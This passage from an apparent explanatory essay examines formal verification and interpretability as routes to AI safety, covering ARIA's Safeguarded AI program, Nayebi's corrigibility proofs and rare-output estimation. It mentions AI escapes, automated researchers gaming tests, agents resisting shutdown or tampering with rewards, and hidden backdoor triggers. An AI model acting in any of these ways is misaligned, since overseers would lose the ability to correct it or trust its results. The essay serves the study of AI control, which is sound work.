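| Safety specification | A statement of which effects are acceptable | People's intuitive judgments | A formal statement of everything people want, in every context |
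| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification, according to the world model | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to check |

One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a machine that makes DNA. The specification rules out sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen or a poison, and the world model describes how molecules cause disease. An AI system may design a sequence, but it must also show that the risk stays below a set limit. Engineers don't need to understand the AI, because they check what it produces. They could use even a misaligned system, as long as the verifier rejected every unsafe output. Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the world for signs that the world model is wrong, and keep a simpler backup system ready to take over.

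Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further and call proof the only path to controllable superhuman AI. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and a program of about 300 lines can check any proof written in one widely used format. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write a program and the proof that it is safe, as long as the AI didn't write the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the powerful systems deployed this way would be ordinary code, because the inside of a language model is too messy to verify. Neural networks would help discover the methods, and people would keep control of the specification. Secure hardware would run only programs that came with a proof.

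They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently capable AI may find. This follows from a theorem of logic about formal descriptions, but a safe program may have a proof that nobody has found, perhaps because it is too long. A proof also rules out only the attacks that the formal description includes. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

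### The UK's Safeguarded AI program

The largest practical attempt described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that Dalrymple designed for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder. It began in 2024. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as power grids. Success was supposed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

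The program has since changed direction. Dalrymple canceled a competition to develop specialized AI for the task. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so he thought general models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for writing and checking proofs.

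Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program from the start, later took over from Dalrymple. She writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects that share £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program ends in late 2027.

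There is good evidence that this narrower goal is achievable. Ammann cites an earlier American program in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter. But Ammann's program now mostly uses AI to verify other software, which falls far short of verifying the AI itself. She also writes that how much the program can gain from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, so her team is watching whether alignment methods keep working as capabilities advance.

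### When the model or the specification is wrong

A proof can be valid and still rest on a false description of the world. If the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had proved its yield from their physics, in which lithium-7 was almost inert, they would have proved the wrong yield. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised."

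Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's physics is accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, and that a specification can require a system to stay within those conditions. This reply works better for Goertzel's example than for Bravo, where the designers knew the general laws but were wrong about one reaction. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so others can challenge them.

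A world model can include its own uncertainty, too. Suppose that, at each step, it has at most a probability e of being wrong. A system proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − e)^n.

If the model's error rate, e, is 1 in 1,000 steps, this guarantees only a 37 percent chance of safety over 1,000 steps. Guaranteeing a 90 percent chance over the same number of steps would require an error rate below about 1 in 10,000. Someone would also have to establish that rate, presumably by comparing the model's predictions with real events.

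People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for every response in a set of possible human responses, which avoids having to predict exactly what anyone will do. But if the set is too small, it leaves out the response that causes harm, and if it is very large, the verifier may have to reject almost everything, because little useful advice is safe no matter what the listener does with it.

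They also reply that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated takeover plan would itself need an accurate world model, so such models must be possible. That seems right, but people might not be able to read the AI's model, or build one themselves before they needed it.

Specifications raise similar problems. Nobody has a formal definition of harm that covers every case. Engineers can substitute something measurable, but a capable system may satisfy the measure while still causing harm. A specification that an AI should never lie is also hard to check, because that requires a way to tell what the AI believes.

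Yudkowsky thinks mathematics can't prove an AI safe, even in principle, and says the mathematical papers his institute used to publish about AI were never an attempt to do so. He and the supporters of verification disagree more about how much of the danger a formal statement can capture than about mathematics. A proof can establish that a lock opens only for the right key, but the building's safety also depends on its windows and on whether someone can talk a guard into opening the door.

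One reply is to prove narrower properties than alignment. Dalrymple and colleagues list some that engineers could state exactly, such as that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials, that a DNA machine can't make certain pathogens, or that an AI chip stops working after a set time. Proving these would strengthen control over an AI without showing that it is aligned. Such proofs might have helped with the escapes of 2026, but only partly. In the early incident that Anthropic overlooked for months, a configuration error had connected a test to the internet, and a proof about a firewall's code assumes that someone has installed the firewall and set it up correctly.

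### Undecidability and a proof of corrigibility

Some critics of verification cite the proof that no program can correctly predict what every other program will do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies this result to AI safety. For any program P, someone could build an agent that does nothing unless P finishes running, and then does one forbidden thing. If a checker could tell, for any agent in any environment, whether the agent would ever misbehave, its answer for this agent would reveal whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every P, so the checker can't exist.

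This rules out a universal checker but not proofs about particular systems, so the interval proof for max(0, 2a − b) is still valid. Engineers can avoid the problem by building only systems simple enough to verify, although Nayebi doubts that AI developers would accept this restriction. His alternatives are to settle for statistical guarantees, to add several layers of protection, or to check behavior over a limited number of steps. He proves that a checker can do the last efficiently under certain conditions. But an agent that passes the check may misbehave later, so somebody has to keep checking.

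Most of the paper concerns corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. Nayebi proves that a single ordinary reward can't guarantee it in every environment, because an agent may earn more by staying on or by tampering with the reward. He therefore gives the agent five separate values, in order of priority:

1. waiting for human approval
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
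4. avoiding irreversible effects
5. doing its task.

The weights on these values must be far enough apart. Suppose they are 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task is worth between −1 and 1. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 8 = 16 points over acting. By the paper's formula, the most the agent could gain elsewhere by acting is 8 for truthfulness, 3 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task, or 13 in total, so it waits however attractive the task is.

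Nayebi also allows for an agent that has learned these values imperfectly. If its estimate of the total score is never off by more than a small amount, and its planning is close to optimal, the probability of a violation is also small. The limit on the estimate's error is the hardest condition to meet. It must hold in every situation the agent could encounter, including those missing from its training, so a finite set of tests can't establish it. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine-learning one of gathering the right data and generalizing from it. But that leaves open whether good behavior in tested situations extends to untested ones, which people hoped proof would settle.

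The result for many steps has another restriction. Let γ be the value the agent places on a reward one step from now, as a fraction of the same reward today. The smallest safety margin must be greater than

2 × W × γ ÷ (1 − γ),

where W is the sum of the weights when the task is worth at most 1. In the example, W is 21 and the smallest margin is at most 1, so γ has to be below about 2 percent. No set of weights that meets the paper's other conditions would allow γ to reach 10 percent. The theorem therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future, and an agent running a long project would need to care much more. The four safety values look only one step ahead, so a more patient agent might also be corrigible, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

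The proof also assumes that any new agent the first one creates inherits exactly the same five values. Corrigibility is narrower than alignment. Nayebi shows that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good unless its human overseer reliably switches it off when that would be better.

Nayebi chose a short list of values for a reason he develops in a second AAAI paper, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2026). He treats alignment as a conversation in which N agents, some of them human, try to reach approximate agreement on M objectives. In the worst case, the information they must exchange grows at least in proportion to M × N² × log(1/ε), where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. This minimum doubles when the number of objectives doubles and quadruples when the number of agents doubles. Nayebi concludes that once there are enough objectives or agents,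 no amount of computing power can remove this requirement.

He also proves that agents that learn from a limited number of examples will inevitably exploit flawed rewards to some extent when the range of possible situations is large. The examples will not include rare situations with serious consequences. He advises concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would matter most, which requires people to know what those are.

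### Cheaper proofs

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to transform the search for proofs, and it has. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, published in October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced the checked proof in 24 days and found errors, mostly minor, in the published arguments.

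This weakens the old objection that proofs take too much expert labor. If the same methods work on large programs, software developers could ask for proofs where they now rely on tests, and redo them whenever the code changes. Proofs are also harder to cheat on. An AI rewarded for passing tests can write code that works only on those tests. Some of Anthropic's automated researchers did something similar when they found ways around the task. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker accepts code only if it is correct in every case.

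But Axiom's agents were proving a theorem whose statement mathematicians had agreed on decades earlier, in terms with exact definitions. Nobody has a comparable statement for "this model reliably pursues what its users intend." A proof checker will accept a correct proof of whatever statement it receives, even if that statement doesn't establish safety. For example, an AI could quickly prove that the output of max(0, 2a − b) never exceeds 10, but the proof wouldn't help if the machine breaks when the output reaches 1.5.

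As proofs become easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these more carefully. AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases they don't cover. But a misaligned AI might leave out the case that matters, and the proof checker wouldn't detect the omission.

### Looking inside a model

Inspection might reveal a danger that nobody had thought to specify. Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* compares an AI whose rule is to tell people the truth with one whose rule is to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date, and then lie. No behavioral test before that date can distinguish them, and the article concludes that researchers can't know whether a model will misbehave until it is too late. That is true if researchers can only watch what the model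 does, but someone who could read the rule would see the date in it.

Nobody can yet read a large model this way, because its rules are spread across billions of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which calculations inside a network produce its behavior. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that AI will eventually do this well enough to turn a network into ordinary code that engineers can verify. Dalrymple and colleagues are less sure, because a skill can be much more complicated than the world it applies to. For example, a program that plays chess well is far more complex than the rules of chess. They also note that someone could hide a trigger for bad behavior in a model and make it as hard to find as a cryptographic code is to break.

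A less ambitious aim is to estimate how often a model will do something very rare. If it misbehaves once in a billion runs, ordinary testing would need about three billion runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, is looking for ways to estimate such rates from a model's structure.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when two of its internal signals are both unusually strong, and each is that strong in 1 run out of 30,000. If the signals are independent, they will coincide about once in 900 million runs, so a million runs would show each strong signal about 33 times but probably never both at once. If they always occur together, the rate of misbehavior is 30,000 times higher. Estimating that rate therefore requires understanding how the signals are connected, and the network's weights contain that information.

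*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, tests two approaches on small language models. One searches for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for having favored them. The other fits a simple statistical description to the model's internal signals and extrapolates from it. Both did better than ordinary sampling. The search was the more accurate of the two, which is a little disappointing because a search can't help with a trigger that is too well hidden to find. Both approaches also need a description of the inputs the model will receive, which is hard to supply for a model in open-ended use.

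Wu and Hilton could tell which estimates were accurate because their models were small enough to run billions of times. Checking a one-in-a-billion estimate this way for a frontier model would take far more compute. Interpretability tools are also hard to check on frontier models. Tegmark and Omohundro propose testing them on networks trained to follow a known procedure, such as sorting a list, to see whether the tools recover it. If researchers check a tool only on simple networks and then rely on it for a much stronger model, they are again assuming that evidence from a predecessor carries over.

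Interval reasoning needs no track record on smaller networks because its validity follows from arithmetic. If it fails on a large network, the failure is visible because the range of possible outputs it gives is too wide to use. A tool that looks for signs of deception, however, can fail without anyone noticing. The signs it learned from weaker models may be missing from a stronger one, or developers may have trained the stronger model against the tool until the signs disappeared.

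Developers can reduce this dependence by checking a tool on the successor itself. They could compare the tool's estimates with direct counts for behavior that occurs once in 1,000 or 100,000 runs before trusting it about anything rarer. They could also train a known fault into a copy of the new model and ask a separate team to find it. This is a better test than any small model allows, because the copy has the same size and design as the original. But a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and developers can't measure the difference using only faults they already know about.
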